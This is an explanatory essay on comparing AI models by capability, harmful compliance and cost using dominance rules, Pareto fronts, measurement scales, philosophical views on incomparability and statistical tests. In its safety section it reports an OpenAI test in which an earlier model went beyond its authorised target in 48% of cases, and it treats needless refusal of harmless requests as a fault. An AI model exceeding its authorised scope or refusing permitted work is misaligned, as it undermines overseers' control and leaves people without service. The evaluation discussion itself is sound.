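# Comparing AI models on capability, safety and cost: dominance rules, threshold rules and what they can establish

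## What is compared, and the three questions a comparison can answer

Choosing an AI model for deployment means weighing how well it does the work, whether it refuses to help with harmful requests, and how much it costs to run. One model rarely leads on all three. Decision analysts have worked on such problems since at least the early 1970s, under names such as multi-criteria analysis, but people who choose between AI models still rely heavily on leaderboards, public tables that rank models by a test score. *ML Compass* (Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) scored models for two uses, general conversation and health advice, with cost and minimum standards as explicit constraints. Its recommendations could differ materially from a ranking by capability alone.

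Suppose a company wants a model to handle its customers' requests and has run five candidates through the same tests.

| Model | Task success (%) | Harmful-compliance rate (%) | Cost ($ per 1,000 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4.0 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 1.0 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 2.0 | 20 |
| D | 78 | 2.5 | 45 |
| E | 68 | 3.0 | 25 |

Task success is the share of test tasks that a model completes correctly. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that it carries out. A has the highest success rate, B the lowest harmful-compliance rate and C the lowest cost, so the company's choice depends on which measure it uses. D is not the best on any measure, but it is safer than A and cheaper than B. Only E looks easy to drop, because C is better on all three measures (C *dominates* E).

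### Best, good enough, and in what order

When the company asks which model to deploy, it may want to know which of the five is best, which are good enough, or how all five rank from first to last. The French decision analyst Bernard Roy called these tasks choice, sorting and ranking. Colorni and Tsoukiàs, in *Rating or Sorting*, distinguish them more exactly. Ranking compares the options with one another, and choice is a ranking with only two classes, the chosen and the rest. Sorting, which they would rather call rating, compares each option with an external standard, as when an employer divides applicants into the rejected, the accepted and those to discuss further.

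Changing the list of candidates can change which model is best, but it doesn't change whether a given model meets fixed requirements. Suppose the company requires at least 75% success, at most 3% harmful compliance and a cost of at most $65 per 1,000 tasks. B and D pass, and they still pass if a sixth model comes on the market next month, even though the new model may be the best on the list.

The limits also don't determine whether B or D is better. If the company values success above everything else, its best model is A, which fails the limit on harmful compliance. If that limit were tightened to 0.5%, none of the five models would pass, though one of them would still be the best. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, warns more generally that the "best" option may fail to improve welfare, in which case doing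 nothing could be preferable.

A full ranking shows which model is best, but not which models are acceptable. If the company knows only that B is best, it can't work out how the other models rank, so it doesn't know which one to use when B's provider has an outage.

People often take the questions one after another. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, UK guidance that accompanies the Treasury's appraisal manual, has officials first discard the options that fail set standards. If no option left dominates the others, they weigh the trade-offs and rank the remaining options.

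### Criteria and their scales

A criterion is one respect in which the company compares the models, with a stated measure and a stated better direction. Higher is better for task success, and lower is better for the other two columns. Before the columns go into a formula, they must all have the same better direction. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each metric as a voter that ranks the models, and it flips the sign of metrics such as response time. The same change to the harmful-compliance column turns B's rate into −1.0, the highest value in the column. Without it, A would rank as the safest model because its harmful-compliance rate is the highest.

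A comparison also depends on what the numbers mean. The manual's practice example is a family choosing a toaster using prices in pounds and star ratings for evenness of toasting. The family can subtract one price from another, but it cannot tell from the ratings whether each extra star marks an equal improvement in evenness.

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Three of its four types can serve as criteria. The fourth, the nominal scale, cannot, because its numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

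| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What one may do with the numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only (ordinal) | Any that keeps the order | Say which model is better; apply a limit; take a median | A risk grade of low, medium or high |
| Meaningful differences (interval) | A new unit and a new zero point | All of the above; take means and weighted sums | Temperature in Celsius |
| Meaningful ratios (ratio) | A new unit only | All of the above; say "twice as much"; divide | Cost in dollars |

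Knowing the order of risk grades isn't enough to compare models by their average grade, because the average depends on the number assigned to each grade. For example, one model might be graded "low" and "high" on two tests, and another "medium" on both. If low, medium and high are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both models average 2. If they are coded as 1, 2 and 10, which keeps the same order, the first model averages 5.5 and the second still averages 2. Gordienko and colleagues raise the same difficulty for benchmarks that include ordinal criteria such as interpretability.

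All three columns in the company's table are ratio scales, so it makes sense to say that B costs three times as much as C, or that A complies with twice as many harmful requests as C. It also makes sense to divide cost by success rate, which gives about 4.4 cents per completed task for A and 7.5 cents for B. But success is a ratio scale only as a share of these particular tasks. The ten points between C and B may come from easy tasks and the ten between B and A from very hard ones, so as a measure of ability the column may show little more than how the models rank.

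Published scores can be harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives its results as percentages. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on a level is the square of the human's number of actions divided by the model's, capped at 100%. The percentage is therefore not the share of games solved, and a model that needs ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%.

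Squaring can reverse the order of two models' averages, even though it keeps their order on any single level. For example, a human solves each of two equally weighted levels in 30 actions (the real benchmark gives later levels more weight). Model X needs 60 actions on both levels, while model Y needs 40 on one and 150 on the other. Without squaring, X averages 50% and Y averages 47.5%. With squaring, X averages 25% and Y averages about 30%.

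Stevens was willing to allow averages of ordinal data, which he thought often led to fruitful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using the whole typology to guide statistical work, partly because it ignores later developments in data analysis. Even if they are right, the idea behind the typology gives an easy way to test a conclusion, which is to recode the numbers in a way that keeps everything known about the models and check whether the conclusion still holds.

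### Complete orders, partial orders and transitivity

Each column on its own ranks the five models. From best to worst, the order is A, B, D, C, E by success; B, C, D, E, A by harmful compliance; and C, E, A, D, B by cost. Each order is *complete*, meaning that for any two models, either one is better or they tie. Each is also *transitive*, meaning that if one model is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

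One rule counts a model as better than another only if it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. The five models form ten pairs, and this rule ranks only one of them, placing C above E. In each of the other nine pairs, each model beats the other in at least one column. An order that can leave pairs unranked is called a *partial* order.

Treating an unsettled pair as a tie leads to a contradiction. The rule leaves two pairs unsettled, C and A, and A and E. If both were ties, C and E would also have to tie, but C is better than E in every column. So "neither is better" can mean either that the models are equally good or that the rule doesn't rank them, and only the first justifies choosing between them at random.

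Even sensible rules can fail to be transitive. Suppose the company treats success rates within ten points of each other as equal, since small gaps may be noise. Then A (90) equals B (80) and B equals C (70), but A is better than C. A worse failure occurs when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because then none of the three is best. A complete and transitive order of a finite list always has at least one best model.

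### Each row is a configuration

Each letter from A to E stands for a model as the company tested it, at a certain reasoning effort, with certain tools and safeguards, and inside a certain harness (the software around the model, which manages its tools and what it remembers between requests). Changing any of these can change the numbers, sometimes by more than changing the model does.

The clearest recent case is ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in two harnesses and published both sets of results on launch day. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

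| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, changing only the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Score and cost also did not rise steadily with effort. In the Standard harness, maximum effort gave the best score at the lowest cost, and turning reasoning off gave a better score than low effort. In the Provider Adapter harness, high effort scored best but maximum effort was about $1,500 cheaper, so there is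 still a choice between score and cost.

Comparing scores across harnesses produces false gaps between models. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8%. That gap is already very large, but many reports widened it by comparing Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch in a correction of the outlet's own coverage.

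When rivals are closer, the configuration can reverse their order. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%. In July 2026 OpenAI reran Sol with two settings of its own programming interface, one that retained the model's reasoning between steps and one that summarised old context instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol then scored 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if the developer reports settings and cost clearly. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. An earlier test supports this distinction. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an environment that the harness builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

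ARC Prize reports scores from both harnesses as answers to different questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. A company should compare the configurations it would run. If it plans to use OpenAI's features, it should use the Provider Adapter score for Astra and test each rival with its own provider's features. If it wants to be able to swap providers behind a common interface, the Standard harness is closer to its situation. If it puts a filter in front of model A to block harmful requests, it should test the combination as a sixth candidate, because the filter may change all three of A's numbers.

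### What the capability, cost and safety figures measure

Developers and testing firms measure capability mainly with benchmarks, and some researchers combine many benchmarks into one score. That score depends on how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses average scores, so splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same.

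The price per token (the unit of text by which providers bill) is a poor guide to cost, since models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. For example, The Next Web reports figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that put Astra's token prices at two and a half times Sol's, but the cost of a task at only 75% more at maximum effort. Digalakis and colleagues suggest using the expected cost per interaction, which reflects both the price and the number of tokens used.

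Safety is the hardest of the three to reduce to one number. Testers measure a model's harmful-compliance rate by sending it a set of harmful requests and recording the share it fulfils. The result depends on which requests they choose and how hard they try to get round a refusal, and an unweighted rate counts a rude joke the same as a recipe for poison. A model can also score 0% by refusing everything. Its rate of needless refusal, the share of harmless requests it refuses, would then be 100%, which is a serious fault for a company that serves customers. Of two models with the same 2% harmful-compliance rate, one may refuse 1% of harmless requests and the other 15%.

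Other dangers do not involve a harmful request. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the scope it was given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the comparison is like for like only if both models ran under the same safeguards. A model could do well on this test and badly on harmful compliance, or the reverse. In the company's table, B's 1.0% makes it the best of the five at refusing harmful requests. If the company also worries about needless refusals or about agents that exceed their instructions, it needs another column for each, and B may not lead in them.

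## Dominance, and why an undominated model need not be the best

C beats E in every column, so it is the better choice whatever the company's priorities, as long as the three columns cover everything the company cares about. The company can drop E without deciding how many dollars a percentage point of success is worth. This is dominance, the least controversial way to compare models on several criteria. However, it usually leaves several models to choose from and doesn't help choose among them.

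### Weak and strict dominance

As before, flip the signs of harmful compliance and cost so that higher is always better. If model x has results x₁, x₂ and so on, one for each criterion, and model y has results y₁, y₂ and so on, then:

- x *weakly dominates* y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ on every criterion i and xᵢ > yᵢ on at least one;
- x *strictly dominates* y if xᵢ > yᵢ on every criterion i.

People who say "dominates" without an adjective usually mean weak dominance, and the word has that meaning here too.

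C dominates E in both senses. The definitions differ only when two models tie on some criterion. Suppose a reseller offers B at $65 per 1,000 tasks instead of $60, with the same success and harmful-compliance rates. B dominates the reseller's version weakly but not strictly, because the two differ only in price.

*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) uses strict dominance to find the models that no other model beats on every objective. It studies arenas, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The paper argues that a user who cares only about an objective on which two models tie has no reason to discard either of them on performance. Strict dominance also avoids the need to confirm exact ties with noisy votes. It suits a public list whose readers have different priorities. Weak dominance is better for a company that cares even slightly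 about cost, because such a company has no reason to pay the reseller.

The *undominated set*, or Pareto front, contains the models that no other candidate dominates. In the company's table these are A, B, C and D. A, B and C each lead on one criterion, so no other model dominates them. D leads on none, so the company has to compare it with each of the other models. A complies with more harmful requests than D (4.0% against 2.5%), B costs more ($60 against $45), and C and E complete fewer tasks (70% and 68% against 78%), so none of them dominates D.

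Dominance is transitive, and no model dominates itself. So if the company starts from a dominated model and repeatedly switches to one that dominates its current choice, it never returns to a model it has left. On a finite list, it must reach an undominated model. Any such list therefore has at least one undominated model, and every dominated model on it is dominated by an undominated one.

### No weights and no common scale

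C's success rate is two points higher than E's, its harmful compliance rate is one point lower, and it costs $5 less. Because C is better on all three measures, every weighted sum with positive weights puts it above E. A's success rate is 20 points higher than C's, but its harmful compliance rate is two points higher and it costs $20 more. Whether A scores higher than C depends on the weights, which is why dominance doesn't rank them.

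The definitions also depend only on the order of the results on each criterion, not on the size of the gaps. If the company replaced cost with its logarithm, or success rates with ranks, C would still dominate E and the result for every other pair would stay the same. So dominance, unlike an average, is valid for ordinal criteria such as risk grades.

Shan and colleagues use this property. They assume that each model has a hidden score on each objective, and that the chance of people preferring one model to another depends on the difference between the two scores. Rather than estimate these scores, they estimate how often each model beats a randomly drawn opponent. A model with a higher hidden score also wins more often, so both measures rank the models in the same order on each objective and give the same undominated set. They applied the method to arena votes collected up to July 2025,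 with coding, mathematics and instruction-following as the objectives, and identified three undominated models.

A change of scale that merges different results can change which models are dominated. If the company records only whether a model's harmful-compliance rate is under 5%, all five models tie on that criterion. A then weakly dominates B and D, because it completes more tasks than either at a lower cost. Under strict dominance, the tie keeps every model on the list, even E, because no model can be better than another on every criterion when they all tie on one.

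### When it is safe to discard a dominated model

Discarding dominated models can be a mistake if the comparison leaves out a criterion that matters. The company's undominated set changes a good deal depending on which columns the comparison includes.

| Criteria compared | Undominated models |
|---|---|
| Success and harmful compliance | A, B |
| Success and cost | A, C |
| Harmful compliance and cost | B, C |
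| All three | A, B, C, D |

A company that measured only success and cost would discard B, the safest of the five models, because A is both cheaper and more successful. It would discard D whichever two of the three criteria it measured, because for each pair some other model dominates D, although no model dominates D on all three.

A recent medical benchmark shows the same effect with real models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. Of these decisions, 1,586 came from US treatment guidelines. The other 419 came from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer, and a model had to match the treatment the doctors gave. The scores below are the share of decisions each model got right, and the costs are for running each model on the benchmark.

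| Model | Guideline score | Case-report score | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.322 | 0.207 | 2.07 |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | 0.318 | 0.273 | 2.26 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.315 | 0.234 | 3.17 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.325 | 0.338 | 3.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.230 | 0.198 | 9.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.277 | 0.206 | 10.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.158 | 0.197 | 16.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.372 | 0.280 | 20.68 |
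| GPT-5.5 | 0.302 | 0.250 | 38.60 |

Zhang and colleagues found three models that were undominated on guideline score and cost: GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 was the most expensive of the nine models and scored below all three. Dominance doesn't settle which of the three to choose, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 14% higher than GLM-5.1 but cost five and a half times as much.

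If the case-report score becomes a third criterion, Qwen 3.6-Plus joins the front. GLM-5 is slightly cheaper and slightly better on the guidelines, but it does much worse on the case reports, and the two models that beat Qwen there both cost more. Whether this should save Qwen depends on whether the case reports are relevant to the hospital's choice. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, and Zhang and colleagues treat the case-report score as a measure of how well a model reproduces particular doctors' decisions. They don't treat it as a measure of clinical quality. (The guideline scores of GLM-5 and Qwen are also too close for the test to tell apart, so chance may have kept Qwen off the first front.)

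Neither front includes a measure of safety, so a hospital that saw only a chart of cost against guideline score would miss safety differences between the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best guideline score, but in 6.0% of the case reports it recommended at least one drug that the reference answer ruled out, the highest rate of the nine models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to an answer before they had the information they needed on about 21% of the guideline questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven.

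*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses dominance to define a fault in a model. A model overthinks a task if another model is at least as accurate with fewer tokens. Across 14 basic tasks such as sorting and division, Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 78.9% accuracy with about 380 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to produce long chains of reasoning, averaged 72.2% with about 6,070. The definition doesn't require deciding how many tokens a point of accuracy is worth. But it supports discarding Phi-4-reasoning only for tasks like these, because the comparison doesn't include performance on harder problems as a criterion.

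Even with every relevant criterion included, the rule assumes that the company will use only one model and that the dominating model will stay available. If C's provider has an outage, E becomes the cheapest model available, and no remaining model dominates it. A company that cares mostly about cost would rank C first and E second. If it had discarded E at the start, its fallback would be A, at $40 per 1,000 tasks instead of $25.

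Dominated models can also be useful in combination. In the oncology benchmark, GLM-5 dominates Minimax M2.7 on cost and guideline score, yet Minimax solved 57 problems that no other model solved, the most of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 34.2% of all the problems, and at least one of Sonnet and Minimax solved 45.3%. A hospital using both could get at most 45.3% right, because it would have to work out which answer to trust when they disagreed. A buyer of several models should therefore compare combinations, just as it would compare a model with and without a filter.

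### Why dominance decides less as criteria are added

Adding a criterion gives each model another chance to be better than its rivals at something. An undominated model can become dominated only if it tied with another model on every earlier criterion. The set of undominated models therefore tends to grow, and the growth is easy to calculate when scores on different criteria are random and independent.

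If we rank 20 models from best to worst on one of two criteria, only the models above a given model can dominate it. The model in place k is therefore undominated if its score on the other criterion beats those of all k − 1 models above it. If scores on the two criteria are independent, the chance of this is 1/k. The expected number of undominated models is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6.

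A third criterion changes only one step. The model in place k must now be undominated among the top k on the other two criteria. By the previous result, the expected number of undominated models among k is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, so the chance that any one of them is undominated is that sum divided by k. Adding these chances for all 20 places gives about 7.3. Repeating the step gives the rest of the table.

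| Number of criteria | Expected undominated models out of 20 | Expected undominated models out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 43.9 |
| 6 | 16.5 | 59.4 |

With six criteria, dominance would remove only three or four of the 20 models. For long lists of n models and a fixed number d of criteria, *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives a shorter formula for the expected number of undominated models, (ln n)^(d−1) / (d−1)!. This formula is too rough for a list of 20, where it gives 4.5 for three criteria instead of 7.3.

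With enough criteria, dominance stops removing models. The chance that one model beats another on all d criteria is 1 in 2^d. Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs, so with nine criteria the expected number of dominated models is at most 380/512, or about 0.7. Ilienko and Jin prove that for long lists of n models, dominance stops removing any at about 2.9 × ln n criteria, which is between eight and nine for 20 models. A company that measures several kinds of harm, speed and quality in different languages can easily have nine criteria.

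Real scores are correlated. Models that are good at coding tend to be good at mathematics too, which makes the front smaller. If all the criteria ranked the models in the same order, a single model would dominate the rest. More capable models also often cost more, which makes the front larger. If a more capable model always cost more, no model would dominate another on capability and price. The nine oncology models happen to fall close to the case of independent scores, which predicts 2.8 undominated models on two criteria and 4.8 on three. The actual numbers were three and four.

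"Our model is on the Pareto front" is a weak claim. A seller can usually make it true by adding a criterion on which the model leads. An undominated model also may not be good enough to use, since no model that ever complies with a harmful request can dominate one that refuses everything.

### Best and maximal

In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Sen (2016) calls an option *best*, or *optimal*, if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. A best option is always maximal, but a maximal option need not be best. If the company is comparing only two models and can't say that either is at least as good as the other, both are maximal and neither is best.

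If "better" means "dominates", the maximal models are the undominated ones. A, B, C and D are then all maximal, but none is best, because none is at least as good as the other three on every criterion. If only one model were undominated, it would dominate all the others and so be best. If the company later settles on a complete ranking that always puts a dominating model above the one it dominates, the top model will come from the undominated set, so that set is a sound shortlist. But being on the shortlist is not a reason to rank a model first, and some undominated models don't come first under any set of weights.

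Sen describes two ways a pair can remain unranked. In the first, which he calls tentative incompleteness, more information or more thought would settle the ranking. Buridan's ass, for example, starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better, although one of them probably is. In the second, the pair is still unranked when the reasoning is finished. Sen imagines a man who can stop terrorists either from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people, but not both. The man may reason as far as he can and still find that neither rescue is at least as good as the other.

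Most of the company's unranked pairs are tentative. The company hasn't yet decided how much extra harm or spending it would accept for ten more points of success, and once it does, it may well rank A above C. Dominance doesn't rank the pair because it doesn't take such trade-offs into account.

The company may have to launch before it has decided which model is best. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. He recommends that they take a maximal option, just as Buridan's ass should have gone to either haystack. A rule that allowed only best options would leave the company with nothing to deploy. Choosing A, B, C or D is therefore defensible for now, but choosing E would be a mistake.

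### Undominated models need not be equally good

The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that A and C need not be equally good even if the company may choose either. Let A+ be model A with its cost cut from $40 to $39. The argument has three premises.

1. A is neither better nor worse than C.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than C.

If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C. A+ is better than A but not better than C. So A and C are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better.

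When "better" means "dominates", all three premises are facts about the table. That is why treating unsettled pairs as ties led to a contradiction earlier with A, C and E. The argument becomes controversial when "better" means "better overall", because the first and third premises are then judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. An older version, about preferences, goes back at least to the 1950s.

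The company can test whether it regards A and C as equal by considering a $1 discount on A. If it does, the discount should make it prefer A, so if it remains as undecided as before, it didn't regard them as equal.

Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Raz thinks the two options are *incomparable*, meaning that none of the three relations holds between them. He thinks it can still be reasonable to choose either one, because there are good reasons for each and a person may act on either set.

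In *Possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that they are incomparable. She argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par", and supports it with a second argument, about chains. Applied to the company's models, the argument starts from a version of A whose success rate has dropped to 70%. C dominates that version, so the two are clearly comparable. The success rate then rises one point at a time until it is back at 90%. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, C is comparable with every version in the chain, including A itself. Since A is neither better than C, nor worse, nor equal, on her view the two are on a par.

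The argument's weak point is the principle about small changes. This principle fails for dominance, because C dominates the version with 70% success but not the version with 71%. Chang's principle concerns overall value, where such sudden jumps are harder to believe. But arguments that proceed by small, seemingly harmless steps often go wrong. For example, adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, but adding enough grains does.

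John Broome takes a third view, that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether A is better than, worse than or as good as C. On this view there is no gap in the comparison and no need for a fourth relation.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose the company improves A gradually, and there is a range in which A is definitely neither better than C, nor worse, nor equal to it. Because "better" is vague, that range would have a blurred end. Near that end there would be versions of A for which it is false that C is better and unclear whether A is. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that A is then better, so the blurred end disappears. He concludes that the range can't exist. According to the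 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have produced many counterexamples to this principle, which weaken the argument considerably.

The vagueness view doesn't depend on the collapsing principle, though. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy, since both would produce the same hesitation about A, A+ and C. Chang replies that objections based on vagueness are misguided. A simpler possibility is that one option is better and people don't know which. This is often the most likely explanation when a company has run a few tests and never discussed how bad a harmful answer would be for it, and further work could remove the hesitation.

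### A chain of replacements that ends worse

The difference between "not worse" and "equally good" matters most when a company replaces its model several times. Suppose it uses A and may switch to any model the current one doesn't dominate. In spring it switches to C to save money and reduce harmful compliance. In autumn a new model, F, comes on the market.

| Date | Model in use | Task success (%) | Harmful-compliance rate (%) | Cost ($ per 1,000 tasks) |
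|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | A | 90 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Spring | C | 70 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Autumn | F | 88 | 4.2 | 42 |

Both switches follow the rule. A doesn't dominate C, which is safer and cheaper, and C doesn't dominate F, which completes far more tasks. But A dominates F. Two permitted switches have left the company with a model that is worse than its original one on every criterion, and it could repeat the process the following year. If it then pays a fee to return to A, it has the same model it started with and less money. This differs from the slow decline that can come from accepting a series of small losses, because each switch involves a large trade-off.

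No fixed set of priorities supports both of the company's decisions. In spring it gave up 20 points of success to reduce harmful compliance by two points and save $20. In autumn it accepted 2.2 points more harmful compliance and paid $22 more to regain only 18 points of success.

One way to prevent this is to switch only to a model that dominates the current one, so that every switch brings an improvement on some criterion and no loss on any other. But the company's choice then depends on which model it happened to try first. If it starts with A, it never moves to B, C or D, and if it starts with B, it never moves to A.

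Philosophers wrote their remedies with careers in mind. Nien-hê Hsieh replies that constantly switching careers defeats the purpose of having one, because a career needs commitment to succeed. Something similar applies to a company that has built prompts, tests and staff training around a model, but the argument is weaker when switching is easy, and a common interface can make it easy.

Broome's reply applies better here. In his view, someone who chooses law over music also rejects any musical career worse than the one they turned down. Likewise, when the company chose C over A, it also rejected every model that A dominates, including models that didn't exist yet. It may change its mind about that first decision, but then it should say so and return to A rather than choose F.

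The company can keep the results of every model it has used or rejected and refuse any new model that one of them dominates. This blocks the move from C to F, because A dominates F. The results must remain comparable, so the company may have to rerun old models when its tests or harness change. It also has to remove models that are no longer for sale. If A's provider has withdrawn it, moving from C to F may be reasonable.

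Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can create a reason to stay with one by committing to it. A company can do this by writing down why it chose C. If it records that it gave up 20 points of success to halve its harmful-compliance rate and its costs, anyone who proposes F in the autumn has to explain why that trade was right in spring but the reverse is right now.

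## Dominance when results are noisy or vary from case to case

Each number in the company's table is an estimate from a limited test, although we have treated them all as exact so far. Suppose the company ran every model on 1,000 tasks and 400 harmful requests. C completed 700 tasks and complied with 8 harmful requests, while E completed 680 tasks and complied with 12 harmful requests. Another sample of tasks and requests would have given slightly different counts, and small differences can change which models are undominated.

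### Fronts read off estimates

If the rates in the table are the true ones and the company repeats both tests with fresh material, E has about a 29% chance of beating C on success or harmful compliance. A win on either measure would put E on the front, because C is the only model that costs less than E.

Chance can also remove a model from the front. D's only advantage over A is that it complied with 10 harmful requests, while A complied with 16. If the test were repeated, A would do at least as well as D on this criterion about 14% of the time, and would then dominate D.

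Extra criteria make these errors more common, because a dominated model can reach the front if chance puts it ahead on just one criterion. Suppose C is truly better than E on every criterion, by one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between them). C comes out ahead on a single criterion 84% of the time. With five independent criteria, it comes out ahead on all of them only 42% of the time, and with ten only 18%. Noise therefore causes some of the growth in fronts as criteria are added.

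Shan and colleagues point out that unbiased estimates of the scores can still give a biased estimate of the front, because a tiny change in one score can add or remove a model. They show that the estimated front is correct if every score's error is less than half the smallest margin that determines whether any model is on the front.

### Testing dominance on every criterion together

To claim that C dominates E, the company has to show that C is better on success, harmful compliance and cost. It can run a one-sided test on each criterion at the 5% level and claim dominance only if all three results are significant.

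This keeps the chance of a false claim at 5% or less, however many criteria there are. If the claim is false, C is no better than E on at least one criterion. The company can make the claim only if the test on that criterion succeeds, which happens by mistake at most 5% of the time. The weaker claim that C is better on *at least one* criterion needs a correction, because three independent tests at the 5% level give a 14% chance of at least one false success.

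The price of the joint test is that it often misses real dominance. In the company's data, chance alone would produce a gap as large as C's lead about 17% of the time on success and 18% of the time on harmful compliance, so neither test succeeds. To detect each of these differences 80% of the time, the company would need about 6,600 tasks and 3,000 harmful requests per model. Even then, both tests would succeed only 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 9,000 tasks and 4,100 requests. (Comparing the models task by task on the same tasks usually needs fewer.)

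The test can also be far stricter than its nominal 5% level. If C and E were equal on three criteria and the tests were independent, all three tests would succeed by chance once in 8,000 comparisons.

A failed test doesn't show that E is undominated. The company would need evidence that E beats C on at least one measure to show that. If it has to choose between them today, it should still pick C, since every estimate favours C. The test matters when the company wants to publish the claim that C dominates E or stop testing E for good.

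### Comparing whole distributions

Even exact averages can hide differences that matter. Suppose model X causes harm of severity 1 in 10% of its replies, and model Y causes harm of severity 10 in 1% of its replies. The average severity is 0.1 for both, but Y's rare failures are much worse.

*Stochastic dominance* compares the whole distribution of results. Let the outcome of a reply be minus its severity, so that higher is better, and let F_X(t) be the probability that X's outcome is t or worse. Then, provided the two distributions differ:

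- X dominates Y at *first order* if F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t. Wherever one draws the line for a bad outcome, X is no more likely than Y to fall on or below it.
- X dominates Y at *second order* if the area under F_X up to t is no larger than the area under F_Y up to t, for every t. In symbols, ∫F_X(s)ds ≤ ∫F_Y(s)ds, with both integrals running from −∞ to t. The area is the average amount by which outcomes fall short of t.

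| Outcome t | F_X(t) | F_Y(t) | Area for X | Area for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Neither model dominates the other at first order, because X is less likely to cause harm of severity 5 or more but Y is less likely to cause any harm. X dominates Y at second order, because the area under its cumulative distribution curve up to any given level is never larger than Y's, and is smaller at every level between −10 and 0.

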